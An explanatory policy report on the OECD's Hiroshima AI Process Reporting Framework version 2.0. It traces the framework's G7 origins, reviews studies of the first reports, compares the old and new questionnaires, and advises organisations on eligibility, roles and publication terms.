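# The OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, version 2.0

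## The Hiroshima AI Process and the launch of version 2.0

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic and social policy, runs it at the request of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at a Tech7 event in Paris, one day before the G7's digital ministers met there. Bitkom's *Joint Declaration TECH7 2026* (2026) says that Tech7 brings together the leading technology industry associations of the G7 countries and the EU.

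In its press release, the OECD said that the new version should extend the framework beyond the large companies that design and train AI models to the many firms that build products on those models or use them in their own work, especially small and medium-sized enterprises. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, argued that more firms will adopt AI if more organisations show how they handle security and accountability. The OECD accepts reports at any time but set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analytical review (OECD, 2026). By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to submit a report.

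The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part in its meetings. A different member presides each year and sets the agenda, so the history of the reporting form follows the presidencies of Japan (2023), Italy (2024), Canada (2025) and France (2026). The OECD supplies the permanent staff that the G7 lacks, but neither body can fine a company. The OECD had also worked on AI before. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), counts 47 governments that adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, 38 of them OECD members.

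### The 2023 Code of Conduct

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The leaders wanted discussions within the year on governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign manipulation of information and responsible use. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to report, reproduces the instruction.

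The ministers produced two main documents. The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Code of Conduct turns principles into actions for a narrower group, the organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The code came out on 30 October 2023, the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* dates the ministers' endorsement of the whole package to 1 December 2023. The G7 leaders endorsed it afterwards.

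In plain words, the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are these:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks over the whole life of a system, before and after release. This includes internal tests and independent outside ones, among them red teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
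2. After release, look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse, and deal with them. Prizes for outsiders who report flaws are one suggested means.
3. Publish what each system can do, where it fails, and which uses suit it or do not. Every significant new release should come with a transparency report.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers, including attempts to get around safeguards.
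5. Write, apply and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management, privacy policies among them, and train staff in them.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need particular care.
7. Where it is technically feasible, mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, so that people can recognise it.
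8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and to investment in measures that work.
9. Give priority to AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

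The first action has the most detail behind it. The G7 named seven areas of risk to which developers should pay attention when they test:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
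- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity

Tool use by AI systems appears under health and safety, but there is no mention by name of AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. The OECD has since added them to version 2.0 of the form.

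The code's wording is stronger for some actions than for others. Developers "should" publish transparency reports and secure their model weights. The G7 only "encouraged" them to put appropriate safeguards in place for copyright and privacy, though it added that they should comply with the law. Phrases such as "where appropriate" and "commensurate to the risks" appear throughout. Two companies can therefore follow the same action in very different ways, and anyone using the code as a pass-or-fail test would first have to decide what is appropriate for each firm.

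A hospital or bank that uses a bought-in AI product can now file a report, but it reports against a code that the G7 wrote for developers of the most advanced systems. Some of the code's actions, such as monitoring for incidents after release, training staff and protecting data, make sense for almost any user of AI, but guarding unreleased model weights is relevant only to organisations that have them. To address this, the OECD sorted the questions in version 2.0 by the organisation's role.

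### From the code to a reporting form

The form goes back to the code itself, in which the G7 governments promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable for the 11 actions. They took this up under the Italian presidency, in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. The G7's digital working group then called on the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, and the leaders repeated the commitment in their Apulia summit communiqué.

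According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from 10 countries took part, including developers of advanced AI, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The plan for the rest of the year was to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online interface and propose a brand for participants. By the end of 2024, the G7 had agreed on the questions and the basic rules of operation.

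Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives 15 April as the first deadline. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 19 published reports at the beginning of May 2025 and 24 by late November. The total had reached 25 by 1 May 2026, when Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed nine Japanese organisations, seven American ones and nine from elsewhere. Only six reports had been added in the year after the initial batch, although organisations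 in dozens of countries could take part. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes these 25 reports as the first round.

In March 2026 the OECD announced on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page that a streamlined version would follow shortly, and invited organisations to join a pilot. Participants came from seven countries and included model developers, application developers (firms that build a product or service around a model and offer it to others) and deployers (organisations that use an AI application in their own work). Individual experts also commented. The OECD launched version 2.0 in May.

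France, which held the G7 presidency, had its own reasons to push the form. In the French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press kit for the ministerial meeting, one stated objective is to speed up the Hiroshima Process by getting developers to share their risk management practices in public. The French government called the Process the main multilateral mechanism for governing AI. It also conceded that international talks had turned from safety towards innovation since 2023 and 2024. (The press kit dates the launch of the Process to the Paris summit of February 2025. That is the date of the reporting form; the Process itself began in May 2023.)

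In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 (2026) ministers commended the revised framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing different approaches to AI risk assessment closer together. They also supported efforts to spread it and widen participation. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that Japan's state minister Noriko Horiuchi urged her colleagues at the meeting to use the revision to bring in more small and medium-sized enterprises. The declaration does not commit the G7 to making anyone report. The United States joined the declaration and takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the next round of political support for the framework depends largely on the US government.

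Support for the Process also extends beyond the G7. The Friends Group, founded in May 2024, is a voluntary group of governments that support the Process's aims, and the Partners Community consists of companies and international organisations that work with those governments. In its March 2026 action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) counted 66 countries and regions and 38 partner organisations, and planned workshops on the reporting framework among other projects.

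### The seven themes

The OECD organized the form by theme rather than by action. The version 1 questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, groups 39 questions under seven themes, and each heading lists the numbers of the actions the theme covers. Version 2.0 keeps the same seven sections, as Japan's ministry notes in its guide, but some of the questions differ and the answers now combine multiple choice with free text. The table gives the action numbers and question counts for version 1.

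| Theme | What organisations report on | Actions covered | Questions in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How they define, find and test for risks, and whether outside experts help | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | How they reduce risks and protect data, privacy, intellectual property and model weights | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
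| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | What they publish about capabilities, limits, test results and training data | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | Who is responsible for AI risk, how staff are trained, how incidents are recorded and shared | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | How users learn that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 |
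| 6. Research and investment in safety | What research they fund or join to reduce risks to society | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | What they do for social and environmental benefit and for digital literacy | 9 | 4 |

Unlike the OECD's form, the ministry's table leaves action 11 out of theme 3 and action 7 out of theme 6. The form's numbering fits the questions better, since theme 3 includes questions on privacy policies and sources of training data, and theme 6 includes one on research into content provenance.

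Checking an organisation against a single action requires reading across the themes. Action 10, on technical standards, appears in five of the seven themes, and action 4, on sharing information, appears in four. Actions 3, 8 and 9 each appear in only one. The questions in version 1 are also unevenly distributed, with 24 of the 39 covering risk, security and governance and two covering the labelling of AI-generated content.

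All seven themes concern the organisation as a whole. Bogen and colleagues contrast this with most other AI documentation schemes, which describe a particular dataset or model. A report can show who in a company decides that a model is ready for release, and on what kind of evidence. Readers usually have to go to the developer's own technical documents for a given model's test results.

### What "voluntary" means

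No law requires an organisation to file a report, and there is no penalty for not filing. The G7 described the code as "voluntary guidance" while governments work out more lasting rules. Where those rules exist, they apply whether or not a company has filed a report.

An organisation that reports must attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, answer every question, and complete the form again at least every 12 months, according to the questions and answers on the OECD's pilot site, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In the launch announcement, the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers.

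The only sanction is removal from the HAIP Brand, the OECD's public list of organisations that commit to the code and complete a report. The OECD may delist an organisation that lets its report lapse, ignores a request for further information, knowingly gives false information, or acts inconsistently with its report. OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so in practice the last two grounds depend on someone else, such as a journalist, researcher or former employee, noticing the discrepancy and raising it. A company that reports carelessly also risks being publicly delisted, which it could avoid by not reporting at all.

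## What went wrong with the first form and what version 2.0 changed

Version 1 let organisations answer its 39 questions almost however they liked. Three groups studied the reports, and all found that outsiders struggled to compare the answers because organisations had interpreted the questions so differently. The tick-boxes and role markers in version 2.0 make reports easier to compare, but the form is now longer.

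### Three studies of the first reports

Bogen and colleagues published the most detailed study on 21 January 2026. They read the 24 reports available by then, along with earlier analyses of them, and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, people from civil society, and practitioners at major developers and deployers. Earlier researchers had mostly heard from organisations that filed a report, but Bogen and colleagues also looked for people who barely knew the framework and organisations that knew it well but had not reported.

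The survey is the weakest part of this evidence. Bogen and colleagues found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. This is a convenience sample, so nobody can generalise from it to the AI industry. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group. According to the questionnaire in the study's annex, only people whose organisation had filed a report were asked what filing was like, and at most 24 organisations had filed. The study also gives few figures from the survey, though it does report that about half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. The findings on the form rest mainly on the published reports, which any reader can check.

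Bogen and colleagues disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon give the Brookings Institution unrestricted donations, and state that no donation influenced their findings. All three companies had filed reports under version 1. One of the researchers, Joshua Meltzer, contributed as a senior fellow at Brookings and had moved to a global AI policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Another, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD. The study still criticises some of the best-resourced developers for giving less detail than they could, but none of its recommendations would make reporting compulsory.

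The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks* (September 2025), covers 20 submissions and describes what organisations do under each of the seven themes. In its press release, the OECD (2025) stressed that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The OECD's longer summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives more detail on how the organisations differed. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole. Organisations with very capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Consumer-facing companies published documents such as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), while firms that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms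 were trying out watermarks and similar tools.

The summary describes these patterns with words like "many" and "most" and gives no counts, partly because of the form. When 20 organisations describe their testing in their own words, someone has to decide which descriptions amount to the same practice before counting them.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. They found that companies were writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own staff. A report meant to answer a corporate client's questions about who is responsible for what will differ from one meant to impress students looking for a job, even if both companies manage risk in the same way.

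The OECD and the Tokyo researchers relied on organisations that had chosen to take part, so they could learn little about why others had not. Bogen and colleagues note that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework went on to file a report. Lack of awareness cannot explain why the rest did not.

### How the answers diverged

Version 1 had no page limit and no set format. Reports ranged from 9 pages, for the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, to 60, for Microsoft, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. Half of the reports had 17 pages or fewer. Company size explains only part of the spread. Anthropic filed 10 pages, while MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than 10 employees, filed 22.

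Differences in scope hindered comparison more than differences in length did. Bogen and colleagues classed 13 reports as company-wide, 10 as hybrids that combined general policies with material on particular models, and one as mainly about specific models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore learn how one tested a certain model, but only that the other has a testing policy.

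Organisations were also unsure which role to write from. A telecoms company might train its own model, sell a product built on someone else's and use a third in its call centres. Eight reports took a developer's perspective and six a deployer's, while the other ten mixed the two or did something else. Some companies told the University of Tokyo researchers that they had not known whether to describe models or company policy, or how much detail to give.

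Some questions did not apply to the organisation answering them. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Companies that sell software to other businesses had little to report on curating training data, since their customers control the data. Niche firms often could not see what their suppliers had done, and some concluded that the framework was meant for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

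About a third of the reports referred readers back to earlier answers. The OECD's version 1 questionnaire made this likely by repeating topics. It covered receiving outside reports of incidents in both 1e and 1f, sharing information about incidents in both 4e and 4f, and technical standards in 1g, 4h and 5b. Bogen and colleagues also found that its many questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" drew answers with little detail. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without describing what they did to keep personal details out of a model's training data or its answers.

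There were reasons to leave the questions open. The University of Tokyo researchers found that the loose definition of "advanced AI systems" had let in organisations working with small language models, or with systems that look up documents before answering. A stricter form might have kept them out. Companies also worried about how others would use comparable answers. When the researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly, fearing that simple rankings would discourage participation and lead companies to tailor their answers to the scoring.

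Bogen and colleagues also suspected that some companies wanted to avoid comparison because their practices were weaker than their rivals'. They heard that open-ended questions put some organisations off, since a small firm without policy staff first has to work out what to include and how to present it. More structure can therefore make it easier to take part as well as to compare reports, provided that the fixed answers fit the firm.

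### From open questions to tick-boxes

The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (2026), begins with the responding organisation's role. Respondents tick model developer, application developer, deployer or "other", and may add their size. Icons beside each question show the roles for which the OECD recommends it. Most questions carry all three icons, but the one on sources of training data is recommended only for model developers.

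Besides the boxes and written answers, almost every question has a field for the tools and metrics the organisation uses. Respondents can name entries from the public OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose new ones. If organisations use the field consistently, readers will see which of them rely on the same test. Readers may not see the results, because an organisation can name a metric without giving its score.

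Three pairs of questions show how the approach changed.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from others, to identify risks (1d) | A written answer on how it uses them to spot new issues, update risk assessments and trigger corrective action (2B) |
| Release decisions | An open question on how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development (1c) | A list of testing methods to tick (2), and a written answer on who decides, on what evidence, with whose approval and with which safeguards in place (2A) |
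| Copyright | An open question on how the organisation protects intellectual property, including copyrighted content (2e) | The same question, with ten boxes on training data (9A) and five on outputs (9B), and no dedicated space for a description |

The first two changes address the complaint about thin answers. An organisation can no longer answer just "yes" about incident reports, and it must name the person or body that approves a release. Twelve of the 31 numbered questions still start with a yes-or-no choice, but a "yes" to any of them leads to a follow-up.

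On copyright, however, version 2.0 lets companies explain less. A company that described its approach in two paragraphs in 2025 can now just tick boxes, with free text only under "other" and in the fields for tools and general comments. Some of the boxes are also odd as safeguards. One is for AI training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data, and another mentions a "transformative" process of preparing data. Both phrases resemble legal arguments that training does not infringe copyright, so ticking those boxes reveals more about a company's legal position than about what it does to protect authors.

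*Inside AI risk management* (2026), by OECD staff, argues that the new format makes practices easier to compare because readers can see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. The argument holds for counting, since anyone can now add up how many organisations tick "independent third-party red teaming", which was impossible with version 1 without interpreting each answer. The paper also sets 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for the OECD's next analytical report, later than the September date announced at the launch.

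Comparison remains difficult in other ways. Respondents can skip the detailed boxes on secure testing and cybersecurity and describe their approach under "other", so two firms with identical controls may still give answers that are hard to compare. An organisation may tick several roles, but it files one set of answers, and readers cannot always tell which role an answer refers to. The OECD also did not settle whether reports should cover the company or its models. Most questions are about "your organization", and the written answer on risk management (7A) may distinguish between types of system "where relevant", so the mixture of company-wide and hybrid reports could easily continue.

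Question 15 is ambiguous because organisations have to give a single yes-or-no answer on two points: whether they publish documentation on their systems' capabilities and limits, and whether non-technical readers can understand it.

### Whether the form is shorter

The OECD (2026) called version 2.0 "streamlined" in its launch press release, and the number of main questions did fall, from 39 to 31. The section on organisational governance lost three questions, the sections on risk identification, research and global interests lost two each, and the section on transparency gained one.

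Version 2.0 has 43 lettered sub-questions, up from eight in version 1, and the total number of prompts has risen from 47 to 74. The new form also has more than 250 boxes to tick and several times as much text to read.

Version 2.0 involves somewhat less writing than version 1. About 30 of its prompts call for a description or a link, and several of those apply only after a "yes", whereas all but one of the 39 questions in version 1 called for a written answer. Respondents now spend less of their effort composing answers and more of it reading options and finding out which ones are true. This is probably easier for a firm with one person handling AI policy, because a list of possible practices also works as a checklist, but a large company may have to send the list to more departments than before.

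Small firms gain most from new answer options that fit their position. In four parts of the cybersecurity question, an organisation can now tick an option for having delegated the responsibility by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. In version 1, a ten-person company building on another company's model had to explain the arrangement or write "not applicable".

Some repetition remains in version 2.0. Questions 5, 25 and 27B all cover technical standards, and questions 4 and 12 both cover prizes for reporting flaws. Respondents fill in two nearly identical tables of stakeholders, one for sharing incident reports and one for working together on risks. Question 2 lists the same item on national AI safety institutes twice.

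### What the OECD added

AI agents are the largest addition. Version 1 did not mention them. In version 2.0, nine of the 31 questions cover agents or systems that act on a user's behalf, and question 14 is entirely about agents. The OECD says the aim is to keep pace with new technology. According to its summary of the 2025 analysis, participants in the first round had proposed yearly updates to capture emerging risks, with "generative agents" as one example.

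Thresholds for severe risks now have their own written question, 1A. In version 1, the OECD asked how organisations define types of risk "such as unreasonable risks", a phrase respondents could easily overlook. Organisations now have to explain at what point a severe risk would become unreasonable unless they reduced it. The OECD accepts thresholds based on what a model can do, as in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. It also accepts thresholds based on the severity of harm, which suit deployers better. An organisation without formal thresholds can describe how it makes such decisions instead.

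The copyright options in question 9 are also new. For training, they include keeping a copyright policy, avoiding websites known for large-scale piracy, and respecting machine-readable signals from website owners refusing the use of their content. For outputs, they include filters and a contact point for rights holders. The OECD did not explain in its launch announcements why it chose these options.

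According to the OECD's notes to the form, two items come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government publishes among the outcomes of its AI Impact Summit. Question 20 is based on the first commitment, under which companies publish statistics from anonymised usage data to show how people and businesses are adopting AI. A box in question 2 is based on the second, under which companies test how well their systems work in different languages and cultural contexts, especially under-represented ones. Question 20 is an awkward fit for a form about managing risk, since usage statistics describe the economy more than a company's safeguards. The language test fits better because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

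Version 2.0 also has an optional field where organisations can estimate the staff time and annual cost of their compliance work. Bogen and colleagues had found that concerns about cost were holding the framework back. If enough organisations fill in the field, the OECD will have data on compliance costs, for which the evidence so far is anecdotal.

### What wording disappeared

Some terms from version 1 are missing from version 2.0. A search of both questionnaires turns up these changes:

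- **Harmful bias.** The OECD used the phrase in version 1's questions on training data and on public documentation, and "bias" in a question on research. None of these remains. The nearest wording in the OECD's new form is "fairness", "representativeness" and "differential outcomes across user groups". The word "discrimination" has gone too.
- **Disinformation.** It was one of the research topics in version 1. The corresponding list in version 2.0 has "information integrity".
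- **The UN Sustainable Development Goals.** Two questions in version 1 were about AI projects that support these goals, which UN members adopted for 2030. Version 2.0 has one question on projects with "societal or public benefits".

The OECD's launch announcements do not mention these changes or give a reason for them.

The G7 did not change the Code of Conduct, which still lists bias and disinformation among the risks that developers should examine. The form is meant to monitor the code but now matches it a little less closely. An organisation that tests a recruitment tool for bias can still describe the work under data quality and fairness, but one that does no such testing can now leave the subject out more easily, because no question mentions it. Anyone following the topic from the first round into the second will have to search for several words instead of one.

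Version 2.0 also combines two questions from version 1, one on reducing socio-economic and environmental risks from AI and the other on increasing the benefits. The combined question is about "considerations", with energy use and workforce transitions among the examples, and a company can answer it fully by reporting only positive effects.

### How far the changes match the recommendations

Several changes match what Bogen and colleagues recommended in January 2026, but their study was only one influence. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* records that participants had already asked for structured answers, drop-down menus and modules for different roles in 2025. In December 2025, the G7's ministers asked the OECD to make published reports easier to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group. Salesforce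 wrote on the OECD's website, in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, that it had also contributed to version 2.0. "Adopted" in the table below means only that the new version does what the study recommended.

Under version 1, an organisation could report only if it was based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, according to the OECD's reporting site. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that support the Hiroshima Process through the Friends Group but whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. They were unsure whether three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) were excluded, because the EU as a whole adheres to the Recommendation.

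The study suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" form for small firms, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations in the main one. The OECD instead kept a single form and made it easier to use. This avoids a two-tier system, but it means that small start-ups begin with the same 31 questions as Microsoft.

| Recommendation | Status | What version 2.0 does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guidance by role | Adopted | The OECD defines three roles and marks the questions recommended for each. Advisory and research bodies have only an "other" box. |
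| Structured questions alongside open ones | Adopted | Most questions combine boxes with written answers. |
| Quantitative measures | Partly adopted | Organisations can name their metrics and estimate compliance costs, but no question requires a test result. |
| A clear line between current and planned practices | Partly adopted | Respondents can mark agent controls as not yet implemented, and can note which notices to users are planned or in testing. Most other questions have no such option. |
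| Disclosure of audits | Not adopted | Some boxes cover outside testing of AI systems. No field shows whether anyone independent has checked the report, when, or with what result. |
| A stated target audience for each report | Not adopted | The form has no field for it. |
| Filters for comparing reports | Not adopted at launch | The OECD describes a page for browsing reports and mentions no filters. The form does collect the role and, optionally, the size that filters would need. |
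| Wider eligibility | Not adopted | The OECD still requires a base in an eligible jurisdiction, and its list of changes includes no new countries. |
| A lighter form for small firms | Not adopted | All firms use the same form. Role markers and boxes for "not applicable" or delegated tasks reduce the work. |
| Updates after major system changes instead of fixed cycles | Not adopted | The OECD invites organisations to update their reports annually. |

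## Deciding whether to report, and in which role

An organisation considering a report should first check that the OECD would accept one from its country, and then work out which role it would report in, because the role determines how much of the form applies. It should then consider the terms of publication and whether the report is worth the work.

### Which organisations can report

To be eligible to report, an organisation must be from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

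A firm can usually settle the matter by checking whether its country adheres to the Recommendation. All OECD members do, and a country must adhere to it to join GPAI, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. GPAI is a partnership of governments on AI that has joined forces with the OECD's own AI programme. NICT's *What is GPAI?*, from a Japanese research institute, counts 46 participating countries and regions as of April 2026.

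In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues listed 13 countries in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group as excluded: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The exclusion of the three EU members, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, is doubtful. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD and would qualify once they are members. The list may also be out of date, because the group had grown from 58 members in the study to 66 by mid-March.

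Version 2.0 does not seem to have changed the rule. The OECD now describes the framework as open to organisations "across the AI value chain", which refers to their roles rather than their countries. By late November 2026 the OECD's public list had no report from any of the 13 countries, although that could also mean that no organisation there had tried to submit one.

A company in Lagos or Jakarta should write to the OECD before it fills anything in. A group with its headquarters in an ineligible country and a subsidiary in an eligible one should do the same, because the OECD does not define "based in" in its FAQ.

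The other limits are loose. Bogen and colleagues note that the G7's founding documents mention universities, civil society and public bodies alongside companies. They also cite the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter would meet that definition, so few users of AI need to rule themselves out because their systems are too simple. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has reported under both versions.

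### Choosing a role

The OECD defines the roles of model developer, application developer and deployer by what an organisation does with AI. Model development includes choosing the training data and architecture. A deployer typically has day-to-day operational control over the application it uses.

Suppose a ten-person company builds a contract-review tool on another company's language model and sells it to law firms. The company is an application developer, its supplier is a model developer, and the law firms are deployers. If the company also uses an AI assistant for its own bookkeeping, it is also a deployer and can tick both boxes.

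Choosing a role is harder for a firm that has fine-tuned a model, that is, trained an existing model further on its own data. The firm did not design the model, but it chose some of the training data. An application developer that also ticks "model developer" gets only one more question, about the sources of training data. A firm that has fine-tuned a model has something to report there, so adding the role is probably more informative.

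The table counts the questions that the OECD recommends for each role. (The middle icon beside question 2 has no text label, and the count treats it as the application developer's.)

| Section of the form | All questions | Model developer | Application developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
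| 3. Transparency reporting | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Organisational governance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **31** | **30** | **30** | **22** |
| **Total with lettered sub-questions** | **74** | **72** | **72** | **53** |

At the launch, the OECD (2026) presented the roles as a way for each organisation to focus on the questions most relevant to it. This is true for deployers, who can skip nine questions, on subjects such as copyright, secure testing and prizes for reporting flaws, but the small company with the contract tool can skip only one. It has as many questions to answer as the company that trained the underlying model. Its size makes no difference, because the OECD does not mark questions by size band. The company can reduce its work only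 through the answer options, such as the boxes for tasks that a supplier handles under contract.

A small application developer that reported only as a deployer would cut its list of recommended questions by about a quarter, but it would misdescribe itself in the first answer of a public report. Selecting "deployer" as well as "application developer" adds no questions, because every question recommended for deployers is also on the application developer's list.

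The markers are recommendations, so a deployer may answer more than the 22 questions marked for it. The OECD does not recommend question 3, on receiving and sharing incident reports, for deployers, but it is worth answering because a hospital or a bank will often be the first to notice that an AI product has failed. The marking of question 26 is also odd. The question is about telling users that they are dealing with an AI system "developed by your organization", but the OECD recommends it for deployers and not for model developers.

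### The terms of publication

The OECD publishes every report in full on its OECD.AI website, under the reporting organisation's name. Its current terms, on the page where readers browse the reports, make that organisation solely responsible for the content. By submitting, the organisation confirms that it has the necessary internal authorisations and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses, even by accident. It must leave out confidential, proprietary, personal and other sensitive information, because the OECD will not redact anything before publication.

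Companies are most likely to disclose confidential information by accident in the free-text fields on security, where an engineer trying to be helpful can easily write too much. Someone who knows what the company treats as secret should read the whole report before it is submitted, and so should someone with authority to approve public statements.

In its FAQ for the pilot, the OECD reserved the right to ask an organisation for "complementary submissions" between reports and for supporting information that would not be made public, in addition to the attestation of accuracy and the yearly renewal.

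A listing under the HAIP Brand puts the organisation's name, logo and report on the OECD's website. It is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certificate that it complies with the code. A firm can truthfully tell customers that it has published a report through the OECD's framework, but it cannot call itself OECD-approved. Under the current terms, participation also does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

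The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to be based outside an eligible jurisdiction, lets its report lapse, ignores a request or knowingly gives false information. It may also delist an organisation for acting out of line with its report, so the report also serves as a standard for later conduct. A company that ticks the box for independent red teaming in June and ends the testing contract in September would breach that standard well before its next report is due. The safest policy is to report what the organisation does now and to mark plans clearly as plans. An honest mistake seems less dangerous, since the wording on accuracy depends on what the organisation knew.

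It is unclear how strictly the OECD applies the one-year limit. In late November 2026, the latest reports on its public list from at least eight organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, were more than a year old. The OECD may still be enforcing the limit, because it could remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand but keep its old report in the archive.

### Where the OECD's pages disagree

The OECD's pages date from different stages of the revision and conflict on several points. The pilot FAQ predates the launch and repeats the version 1 FAQ almost word for word. Its requirement that organisations answer every question was therefore written for the version 1 form, which had no role markers.

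| Point | Older page | Newer page | Safe course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answers | Pilot FAQ: organisations must answer all questions | Version 2.0 form: in question 7, stages of the AI life cycle that do not apply may stay blank | Leave a blank only where the form allows it |
| Checks by the OECD | Pilot FAQ: staff check the jurisdiction, the completeness of the answers and the links | Current terms: the OECD does not review, screen or verify content before publication | Test every link, and assume that nobody at the OECD will catch an error |
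| Renewal | Pilot FAQ: at least every 12 months | Launch announcement: an invitation to update annually | Plan for 12 months |
| Cut-off for the next review | Launch announcement: 1 September 2026 | Article by OECD staff of 23 November 2026: 15 January 2027 | Work to the January date |

Organisations can mostly avoid the conflict over blank answers by ticking "not applicable", which counts as an answer. All nine questions that the OECD does not recommend for deployers have this box, and so does the one that application developers can skip. The exception is question 26, which has no such box, so a model developer without end users has to explain this under "other".

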